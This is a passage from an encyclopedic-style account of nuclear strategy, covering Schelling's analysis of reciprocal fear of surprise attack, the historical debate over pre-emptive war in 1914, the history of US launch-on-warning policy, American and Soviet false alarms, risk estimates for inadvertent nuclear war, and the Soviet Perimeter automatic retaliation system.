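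The agreement is hard to enforce. An inspector can count radar stations, but R and B also depend on how long the other side will wait to be sure and what risks it will accept in an emergency. Nobody can observe these rules for a future decision. Penalties for cheating don't help either, because while a side that breaks a trade agreement can pay compensation, the first clear evidence that a side has secretly kept its system too sensitive may be a nuclear war.

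A total ban on warning systems might be easier to check, since an inspector could see that there were none. Schelling found that a total ban is also the best bargain that treats both sides alike, if they are equally likely to attack for outside reasons and h is below 1. If one side is much less likely than the other to attack for such reasons, it may insist on keeping some warning, because it has more to fear from its rival than its rival has from it.

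Because neither side can see the other's settings, Schelling returned to remedies both sides can see, such as helping to pay for the other's warning system or giving up the means of surprise. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, presents such cooperation as part of a country's military policy, not a renunciation of it, since a country that wants its missiles to survive has a reason to care how nervous its enemy is.

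### The premium on haste

The 1958 model includes almost nothing about the weapons themselves. Wilson points out that Schelling barely knew the idea of a secure second strike when he wrote it, and took the idea up from Wohlstetter later that year. By 1960, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he was asking for forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flashed. His fullest treatment is in the sixth chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), which the Isegoria blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) excerpts at length.

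Schelling wrote there that the worst confrontation is one in which each side believes it will win if it moves first and lose if it is slow. Athenarium's review of the book quotes him as saying that some weapons put "a premium on haste in a crisis". The likelihood of war then depends on the reward for moving early and the penalty for giving peace the benefit of the doubt. The number of weapons on each side is a poor measure of either. If one aircraft can destroy 45 on an airfield, whose aircraft are still on the ground matters much more than who has more of them.

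Schelling's main example was the summer of 1914. Railways could carry a whole army and its supplies to the frontier in a few days, and each continental power wanted to get there before its enemy. The timetables were so intricate that stopping halfway would have caused chaos, and defensive preparations looked the same as preparations to attack. Russia had a particularly bad choice. Full mobilisation would alarm Germany. Russia could avoid this by mobilising only against Austria-Hungary, but it could not then switch to full mobilisation, so it would be exposed if Germany attacked.

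Schelling thought geography mattered as much as machinery. If a hundred miles of rough sea had separated each country from its enemy, the defender could have sunk the troopships on the way or fought the survivors on the beaches. Attacking first would then have been a disadvantage, so even a government that wanted war would have tried to provoke the other side into starting it.

Schelling saw the same problem wherever a country could get ready for war but not stay ready. Bombers that take off on a warning burn fuel and tire their crews, so they return less ready than if they had never left. The problem also arises with missiles whose liquid fuel does not keep, and with civilians in fallout shelters, who might have to stay there for two or three weeks before any war began. In each case, leaders who have ordered the precaution soon have to choose between attacking while they are ready and letting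 their readiness decline.

This kind of haste can arise even when people have time to make the decisions themselves. The armies of 1914 needed days to mobilise, and the governments had time to exchange many telegrams. Even when Schelling imagined weapons that act at the flip of a switch and arrive without warning, he thought the outcome would depend on who first found the suspense unbearable. Quicker reactions would not make the waiting any safer, because it would be a test of nerve.

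### Two ways to keep a deterrent

A country can ensure that it will be able to retaliate either by detecting an attack early enough to launch its weapons before they are hit or by building weapons that survive the attack. Schelling called warning time and survivability substitutes, since more of one reduces the need for the other. They also compete for funding, because money spent on radar and satellites cannot go into submarines and hardened silos.

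A force that depends on launching within fifteen minutes may deter a planned attack well enough. But when an alarm sounds and the evidence is unclear, its leaders must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing the force, a dilemma built into every launch-on-warning policy. Leaders with a survivable force can wait. Schelling thought this gave "double security", because an enemy who knows that they can wait has less reason to be jumpy. Both sides can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if both have such forces.

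Survivable forces reduce h, because a surprise attack gains the attacker less and harms the victim less. In the earlier illustration, if h falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and everything else stays the same, each side demands so much evidence that it would respond to only about 7 per cent of real attacks before they landed. It could still retaliate after the others. Each side's chance of attacking by mistake or for outside reasons falls from 7.8 to 5.1 per cent, almost as low as with no warning systems.

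Survivability can also require more weapons, an awkward conclusion for supporters of disarmament. In the chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that follows the warning model, Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter its enemy, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. The enemy needs more than 800 if the country has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Cheating on an arms limit is therefore harder when the limit is high. The calculation assumes one warhead on each missile and an attacker who fires everything at once, so it doesn't apply directly to missiles with several warheads. *Arms and Influence* acknowledges the opposing concern that fewer weapons would mean fewer accidents.

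A government that cannot build a survivable force, or whose enemy learns to find its submarines, still faces the fifteen-minute choice.

### How often does it happen?

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. We would expect many more if the fear of being attacked first is so powerful.

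Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* gives a simple reason to expect few pre-emptive wars. War is costly for both sides, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. An advantage from striking first removes every such settlement only if it is larger than the costs of war, and it rarely is. A smaller advantage still reduces the number of possible settlements, so it can contribute to a war that nobody would call pre-emptive. Reiter's count is therefore good evidence that fear of attack seldom causes a war by itself, but weaker evidence that it seldom contributes to one.

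The Israeli case closely fits Schelling's account, and he described the danger a year before the war. Most of Israel's army consisted of reservists, and calling them up took so many people from their jobs that the country could not keep them mobilised for long. The border was near and the ground was hard, so whether an attacker met a small army or a large one could depend on a few days. Schelling wrote that if Israel's neighbours prepared to attack, it would have to decide whether to mobilise, and then whether to strike before the enemy was ready or wait and negotiate.

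### The quarrel over 1914

The First World War is the most important of the three cases, but historians still disagree about whether it belongs on the list. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate how much the mobilisations contributed to the war's outbreak.

There is good evidence of the pressure Schelling described. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia, which mobilised more slowly, could fight at full strength, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on extensive military preparations that stopped short of general mobilisation. It tried to keep them secret, but the Germans found out. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was becoming less favourable "from day to day". Russia ordered general mobilisation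 two days later.

Marc Trachtenberg accepts most of this but rejects the popular conclusion that military timetables forced helpless politicians into war. He argues that Russian leaders tried to hide their preparations because they knew how dangerous these were. He is also struck by how little the governments tried to negotiate a settlement of the dispute over Serbia that had started the crisis. He thinks they were bargaining by raising the risk of war, since that was the main way to make the other side concede. This view is close to Schelling's own theory of threats, but it makes 1914 a poor example of leaders losing control.

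Trachtenberg also finds a good deal of preventive thinking. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", because the army had told him that Germany could still fight without losing, but not in two years. French leaders had similar thoughts. Three days after Germany declared war on France, President Raymond Poincaré worried that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, which would leave Germany as strong as ever and France open to new threats.

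Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum, denies that the two sides were alike. He thinks Germany preferred a European war to a limited punishment of Serbia, while France and Russia prepared to fight because they rightly expected war within days. On this account, the order in which the armies mobilised hardly matters. Stephen Schuker largely agrees, and adds that only Germany's leaders looked for an excuse to strike first. Zagare, in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, argues instead that Germany and Austria-Hungary expected Russia to stand aside. If so, the war came from a miscalculation about Russia's resolve, and neither side needed to fear a first blow for it to start.

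In Schelling's payoffs, h is greater than 1 for Germany as Copeland describes it, since it would have attacked even a rival it trusted completely. Reciprocal fear could not then have been the reason. If Trachtenberg is right, the leaders understood the danger and took the risk anyway. Even if either account is right, the military schedules mattered, since Moltke's warning shows that they put pressure on Germany in the last week. But the schedules explain the timing of the war better than they explain why so many governments were willing to risk one.

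Some of the pressure may also have come from a mistake. Van Evera (1984) argued that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage by 1914, but Europeans believed the opposite and acted on the belief that moving second would be disastrous. He adds, in a passage reproduced in Schools History's *Van Evera on the Cult of the offensive pre-First World War*, that states in this position hide their plans and even their grievances for fear of provoking an attack. This leaves diplomats with less information. Russia's secret preparations are a good example, though Trachtenberg would stress that the Russians knew what they were risking.

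### What a rare event can prove

Defenders of Schelling can reply to Reiter that pre-emptive wars may be rare partly because governments have worked hard to remove the incentive for them. According to Schelling, the alarm over SAC's bombers led the United States to make resistance to attack the chief test for new strategic weapons. It gave up the large, unprotected Atlas missile for Polaris and the Minuteman, which sat in a hardened silo. One Atlas could do as much damage as several Minutemen, but only if it survived until launch.

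The United States and the Soviet Union also learned some restraint. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union apparently avoided any drastic alert, possibly to keep the crisis from getting worse, and the two countries set up a hotline afterwards. Even Wilson, who is sceptical of the idea of strategic stability, accepts that the idea may have encouraged policies that made pre-emptive strikes less likely.

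The reply is plausible for nuclear weapons but does little to explain the century before them, when most of Reiter's wars took place and few governments designed their armies to be able to wait safely. Schelling himself raised a third possibility. People in a canoe may be safer than people in a rowing boat because they know a canoe tips over easily, so they sit still. Fear of a sudden war may likewise have made governments avoid the crises in which one could begin. We cannot tell from the number of wars alone how much of the peace came from sturdier weapons and how much from this caution.

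## Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before the attacking weapons land. Governments have considered it mainly for missiles in underground silos, which cannot move and whose positions the enemy knows. When an alarm is unclear, leaders face the choice Schelling described between launching, which risks starting a war by mistake, and waiting, which risks losing the missiles.

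In a launch on warning, the missiles leave before the first enemy warhead arrives. American officials often call this option "launch under attack". Some specialists reserve that name for a launch that requires evidence from two different kinds of sensor, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

### From detection to launch

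After a run of false alarms, senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) examined the US warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They described two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars later track the missile itself. Because the two detect different physical effects, something that causes a false reading in one will rarely do so in the other.

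The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, and to three other command posts. If the data looked threatening or unclear, officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. The conferences had three levels, each involving more senior people than the last.

1. In a missile display conference, duty officers decided whether an odd signal could be a threat. They held 78 of these in 1979 for possible threats to North America, and another 1,544 for routine reasons.
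2. In a threat assessment conference, senior commanders joined them and could order bombers to prepare for take-off. There were four of these in 1979 and the first half of 1980.
3. In a missile attack conference, the president joined. By October 1980 there had never been one.

The table shows the timing of these steps in an attack by land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive. It is based on 15 minutes' warning from radar, as American planners expected around 1960, and on a 1975 estimate by RAND analysts that missiles reach high altitude seven minutes after the president's decision.

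| Minutes after the enemy launches | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Satellites report the launches and officers check the data | Duty officers, then NORAD's commander |
| 15 | Radars begin to confirm the attack | NORAD's commander |
| 15–23 | Advisers brief the president | The president |
| 23–30 | The order goes out, and the missiles launch and climb | Launch crews check that the order is genuine |
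| 30 | The first warheads land | |

The president therefore has about eight minutes to be briefed and decide. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different years, but the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, also put the decision time at less than ten minutes.

The time the president has to decide depends heavily on how long the later steps take. Analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas once calculated that it took four minutes to transmit and decode the order and another 11 for the crews to carry it out. The president would then have had to decide by minute 15, just as the radars began to report. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later the best-known critic of launch on warning, said that these figures were out of date and that crews needed three minutes at most, which would have given the president more time.

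Submarine-launched missiles leave much less time. The physicist Richard Garwin, in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), estimated that they would reach the silo fields in ten or fifteen minutes. Subtracting the same seven minutes leaves three to eight minutes for detection, all the conferences and the decision.

### How the option entered the war plan

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House on science, briefed President Eisenhower on missile warning. He said that if sensors could detect Soviet missiles at launch, the United States would have time to fire its own before the attack destroyed them.

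Other officials soon objected. Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, heard NATO's commander ask for missiles that could react within two to five minutes of a warning. Smith wondered why a force that was supposed to survive an attack needed to react instantly. The National Security Council's planning staff doubted that the United States would rely on a warning system alone to launch missiles that it could not recall.

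Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, seems to have taken both sides. In 1961 he told a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch many of the missiles. But when General Bernard Schriever cited launch on warning as a reason to buy early-warning satellites, McNamara was furious, according to a witness. He said the country would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. In August 1962 he rejected the satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important.

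That autumn the Air Force began putting the first Minuteman missiles into silos in Montana. The United States had chosen a missile that could survive an attack in its silo, and the Minuteman could also launch quickly. The Air Force secretary told Kennedy that twenty of them could launch in thirty seconds once they were on normal alert.

By 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command were worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silo fields to stop the Minutemen from launching. They thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer but politically unacceptable, and they expected the political objections to fade.

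The technical objections were also weakening. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the White House staff, reported that half of the initial alarms from one radar system were false, but he expected a new warning satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. The satellites entered service in the early 1970s, and Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974.

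Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building missiles that might soon be able to destroy the Minutemen in their silos. In 1970 Paul Nitze, who had objected to Schelling's advice on Berlin, saw three ways to respond. The United States could build a first-strike force, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he also thought the country might be forced into it.

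The option formally entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979, at first for Minuteman missiles only. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, had approved it as an interim measure until the missiles became less vulnerable. During the 1980s planners extended it to bombers and submarine missiles. President Reagan said in a directive that the United States should not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, criticised the reliance on quick launch, but neither ended it.

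### What firing early can deter

The best argument for launch on warning is that an enemy that expects to hit empty silos may never attack. In the title of a winter 1979–80 article in *International Security*, Garwin asked whether launch under attack could make up for the vulnerability of Minuteman missiles. In the 1987 interview he applied the same logic to the Soviet Union, which he expected to keep its remaining missiles ready after a first strike and launch them as soon as the United States replied. American missiles, however accurate, would arrive too late to destroy them on the ground.

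The possibility of an early launch deters an attacker even if the victim's leaders would probably wait. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attack would destroy 900 of them. If the attacker sees a one in four chance that the country will launch all 1,000 in time, it has to expect an average of 325 missiles in reply, compared with 100 if the country always waits.

Many officials wanted deterrence of this kind. In 1970 Brown, then an arms control negotiator, argued that the mere ability to launch on clear warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos risky and unattractive. In 1975 RAND analysts recommended that the United States develop the capability but not announce a policy of using it. That year the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told colleagues it was no disadvantage to "appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard".

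Launch on warning is also cheap. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* describes the main alternative for land-based missiles, a Pentagon plan to move 200 large MX missiles between 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters held missiles. Nevada and Utah refused to take the missiles. The Pentagon put 50 of them in old Minuteman silos instead and kept the option of launching early, which it had adopted as an interim measure.

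Supporters still make the argument about uncertainty. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* adds that accurate conventional weapons may threaten the silos too. This threat strengthens the case that silos are vulnerable but also makes the option more dangerous, since a president might have to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles before knowing whether the incoming weapons were nuclear.

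### What it costs to be ready

Even if launch on warning deters without being used, a government that keeps the capability may find it hard to wait when an alarm comes. The best evidence is Blair's account that, when he was on duty, the missile force and its command system were "geared to this timing". Crews rehearse fast launches, staff prepare short briefings, and every other step in the process is timed for a quick answer from the president. Von Hippel expects US Strategic Command to press for a launch if it is convinced that the attack is real.

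The political scientist John Steinbruner criticised launch on warning in *Scientific American* in 1984. He had already warned that fewer than a hundred warheads on the right targets could leave the United States unable to direct its forces. On this view, the strongest pressure to launch early comes from the vulnerability of the president and the communications system, so better silos would not remove that pressure.

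Officials in the Carter administration raised a more basic objection in 1978. They accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The president and every possible successor would need to know the warning system well enough to judge its reports at once. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass quickly to someone else with that knowledge.

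William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, criticized the option just after it entered the war plan. He thought the warning system was not good enough to show that American silos were under attack. He also objected to the targets, because the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty and some conventional military sites. If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first could destroy many of its warheads. Odom wanted the option cancelled, but his memo probably got no further than his boss.

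His point about targets is damaging because it applies even if the attack is real. A president who waits loses missiles but can learn what the enemy has hit and choose a response. One who launches within eight minutes avoids losing the missiles on the ground but uses them up, possibly against empty silos. This may not matter for deterrence, since Soviet leaders did not know the target list, but it matters a great deal once deterrence has failed.

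Launching on warning also makes the other side's accidents more dangerous. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* reports that in January 1984 a fault in a Minuteman's computer sent its crew a message that the missile was preparing to launch itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied there had been a real risk. But if a Russian missile ever did launch by itself, the United States might turn one terrible attack into a general war by launching on warning instead of waiting.

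### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a mass attack accidentally entered NORAD's live computer system, and screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the same attack appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. Kimball (2019) reports that the emergency command aircraft also took off.

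NORAD took about eight minutes to resolve the doubt, according to the National Security Archive. The warning satellites and other sensors had detected no missiles, and the officers never called the conference that would have brought in the president. Odom had told his boss a few weeks earlier that the warning system was not good enough. The incident partly supports him, but it also shows the value of checking separate sensors.

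The next serious alarm came at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines while his staff telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

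The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

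Even so, the whole incident lasted about half an hour, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed nothing was coming. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

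Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a telephone call at three in the morning to tell him that NORAD's computers showed 2,200 Soviet missiles. Kimball dates the call to the night of 3 June, but some accounts link it to the November alarm instead.

Afterwards Strategic Air Command changed its rules. Its duty officer had been ordered to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now usually had to check NORAD's report against data directly from the sensors first. This reduced false alarms but slowed the response, which is the trade-off at the centre of Schelling's warning model. Hart and Goldwater also worried about missing a real attack, and asked whether officers busy tracing a fault would recognise one that began a few minutes later.

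### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The duty officer at the satellite command centre was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellites' visual picture showed no launches. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. An investigation later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

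*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) summarises Petrov's reasons. Petrov thought that a sudden attack was unlikely even at a tense time and that a real one would involve more than a few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before.

Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The first alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, where such alarms were fairly regular, and there is no sign that anyone there was preparing to act on it. Even if they had believed it, the most they could have done at that stage was make a launch possible, which was still some way from ordering one. Petrov's judgement was good, but it was not the only safeguard against a software error leading to war.

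The last of the well-known alarms came on 25 January 1995, when a radar in north-western Russia detected a large rocket rising from Norway. It was a scientific rocket, bigger than any previously launched from the site. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. It is unclear what happened next, including how long anyone in Moscow was in doubt about the rocket. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were active on the day of the launch, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. No account has him taking the first step towards a launch. Norway has since changed its notification procedure.

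The Soviet Union also had lesser-known false alarms in the 1970s. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The programme simulated an attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised the order as a mistake.

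People stopped these alarms in two different ways. The Americans compared their computers' reports with data from independent sensors. Petrov could check the satellite's picture but had no second system that could confirm or rule out an attack in time, so he also relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like. His reasoning would have failed at NORAD in 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one. Podvig adds that Soviet operators distrusted their equipment because it often broke down. Operators of a more reliable system would see fewer false alarms but might be quicker to believe the ones they did see.

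None of the four alarms came during a direct military confrontation, when officers would have had more reason to expect an attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) also warned that cyberattacks had created a new source of false alerts, although computers had reduced ordinary errors.

### Putting a number on the danger

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the annual chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. Their mean estimate was 2 per cent and their median 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent.

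They built a fault tree, a diagram of the things that would have to go wrong together to cause a mistaken launch. In its simplest branch, a serious false alarm occurs, officers pass it up to the president, and the president launches. If serious alarms came once a year, officers wrongly passed on one in twenty, and presidents launched after one in ten of those, there would be an average of 0.005 mistaken launches a year, or one every 200 years. The full model also includes terrorist attacks that look like the work of the other country, and smaller alarms that officers fail to resolve in time during a crisis.

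The researchers estimated the rate of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would most likely happen once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers from a range.

The weakest part of the risk estimate is the probability that a leader would launch, because no leader ever has. The researchers began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of times a launch could have happened but didn't. After n such cases, the average probability is 1/(n + 2). Ten alarms without a launch give one in twelve, and no alarms give one half. The estimate is therefore high partly because there have been so few tests, and we can learn little from that about how presidents behave. Under this method, halving the number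 of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because officers who have handled fewer alarms have provided less evidence that they handle them well.

The historical record does not rule out the average estimate. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without a mistaken launch would be 45 per cent. At 7 per cent a year, the top of the range, it would be about 5 per cent, so that estimate looks too high.

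About half of the average risk came from periods of low tension. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm during those periods, the average fell to 1 per cent. They also assumed that Russia's warning system and procedures worked much like the American ones. If Russia in fact waits for explosions before launching, most of its share of the risk would disappear, cutting the total roughly in half again.

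### Does Russia launch on warning?

Podvig thinks the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Some of his evidence comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet commission that oversaw weapons programmes and wrote notes in Podvig's copy of a book on the subject. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), which Podvig runs, published two of these notes. According to Khromov, the leadership could order a launch only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

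After an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call with the country's political and military leaders. If they took the alarm seriously, they could send a "preliminary command", which unlocked the system so that a launch order could reach the missiles. They would then wait for sensors to confirm nuclear explosions before deciding whether to retaliate. If an attack had killed them, a backup command post could take over under an arrangement connected with the Perimeter system.

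This gave Soviet leaders a useful step they could take during an alarm and still reverse. The American fail-safe procedure for bombers similarly separated preparing to attack from deciding to attack.

The Soviet Union had practical reasons to wait. It had no radars far beyond its borders, so it would have seen incoming missiles late, and satellites added little time for a decision. American missiles of the 1970s were also too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos. In the late 1960s, during a dispute between rival missile designers, a government commission considered launch on warning but recommended a force that could retaliate after an attack. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began hardening missiles so that they could take off while warheads were still exploding nearby. Leaders could then retaliate during an attack, but they would still wait for the first explosions.

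Blair disagreed, arguing that launch on warning became central to Soviet and later Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, also treated the option as real and urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon it together. Podvig himself accepts that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning alone. Khromov was in a good position to know the official procedure, but his account is weaker evidence of what frightened leaders would have done.

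Russia's published doctrine now points towards Blair's view. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use once there is reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. The doctrine does not require the incoming weapons to be nuclear. Podvig suspects that the government wanted to make attackers less certain, much as American officials did in the 1970s. He sees no clear sign that the procedure has changed, since the geography is the same. But he warns that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous, at a time when hostility between Russia and the United States is at its worst since the Cuban missile crisis.

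The United States still keeps its silo missiles ready to launch before an attack lands, 45 years after Brown approved this as a temporary measure. China seems to be moving toward the same policy. The Pentagon's recent reports on the Chinese military describe work on an "early-warning counterstrike", in which China would detect incoming missiles and fire its own before they arrived. This would be a large change for China, which has long relied on retaliating after an attack.

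### Silos at risk, submarines at sea

Exposure, the danger of losing the means to respond by moving second, was real for missiles in silos but never for the American force as a whole. Henry Kissinger pointed out in 1975 that even if Soviet missiles destroyed the Minutemen, the United States could still reply with submarines and bombers. Soviet planners expected only about 15 per cent of their own mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but they calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, and thought this was enough.

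The two sides did react to each other. More accurate Soviet missiles pushed the United States towards launch on warning. When American analysts learned in the late 1970s that most Soviet land-based missiles could be ready in about three minutes, Odom worried about how little warning there might be. Some of this reaction came from a misunderstanding. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its cautious procedure to the United States, and in 1969 Georgy Arbatov, one of its leading experts on America, told an American official that neither side would wait if it received a warning. Podvig doubts that Washington would have believed an explanation anyway.

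A 1981 Pentagon study examined the case in which human delay came closest to being decisive, an attack in which Soviet submarine missiles struck American command and communications systems 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. The analysts found no combination of equipment and procedures that could assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in time. A faster decision would have shortened only one of those three tasks. The Reagan administration responded by trying to make the communications system sturdier, and left the decision with the president.

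There were also ways to relieve the pressure without speeding up decisions. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if both countries verifiably kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the extra warning time would cut their median estimate from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If only one country did so, the estimate would fall to 0.5 per cent. The United States could also have taken the last of Nitze's three choices and moved its missiles entirely to sea. Getting orders to submarines would have been difficult, but a president could have waited.

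## Automatic nuclear retaliation

If leaders wait out a doubtful alarm and it proves real, the first warheads may kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. Submarines cannot remove this risk, because the surviving weapons are useless without an order. In Wohlstetter's terms, the force clears the second hurdle, surviving the attack, but fails at the third, making and communicating the decision to retaliate. The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, a command system often called Dead Hand, which has come closer than any other known system to letting a machine launch nuclear weapons.

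### How Perimeter worked

The journalist David Hoffman described the system in *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. His account and a similar one by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, suggest the following sequence.

1. Soviet leaders fear a nuclear attack and switch the system on, a step known as the "permission sanction".
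2. Duty officers go to a hardened concrete globe deep underground.
3. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
4. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership. If it can, the decision stays with the leaders.
5. If the leaders have given permission, explosions have occurred and all communications have failed, the officers in the globe can launch.
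6. They fire command rockets, which are modified SS-17 missiles. In flight, these transmit a launch signal to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

Under the American fail-safe procedure, a bomber returned home if its radio failed. Perimeter was "fail-deadly", because a loss of communications counted towards launching. Its other two requirements were meant to prevent a launch when communications failed for an ordinary reason, such as a broken cable.

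Leaders still had to switch the system on, and officers still had to fire the rockets. Between those steps, the system automatically transferred launch authority from the leaders to the officers.

### The trigger that Akhromeyev rejected

The main dispute is over whether Perimeter ever worked without the officers. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile institute, said in a 1993 interview that he and his staff had designed a version that could. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. John Hines, who led a study of Soviet strategy for the Pentagon, conducted the interview, which appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*.

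Surikov's director and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, apparently while he was chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said the automatic trigger "was never realized".

This is one man's memory, which Hines wrote up from notes. But Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own work. If he was right, officials responsible for building weapons were willing to remove the last person from the process, but the military refused.

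Other accounts make the system sound more automatic. The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, quote Hoffman's description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. That could just mean that few steps separated the officers' decision from the launch. It is also unclear how freely the officers could have refused, since they would have been sealed underground with evidence of nuclear explosions and no way to ask anyone what had happened.

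Perimeter may still be in use. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved. But as Warrior Maven points out, it is unclear what he meant by either claim.

### Rockets, orders and letters

The United States also had command rockets. From 1963 to 1991 the Air Force ran the Emergency Rocket Communications System, first with small rockets in Nebraska and later with a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri. Each carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. A crew would record a launch order of up to 90 seconds, and the transmitter would broadcast it to American forces over a wide area. The system did the same job as the last step of Perimeter, but sensors played no part in the decision to use it. The crews who heard the message also had to check that it was genuine and launch their own weapons.

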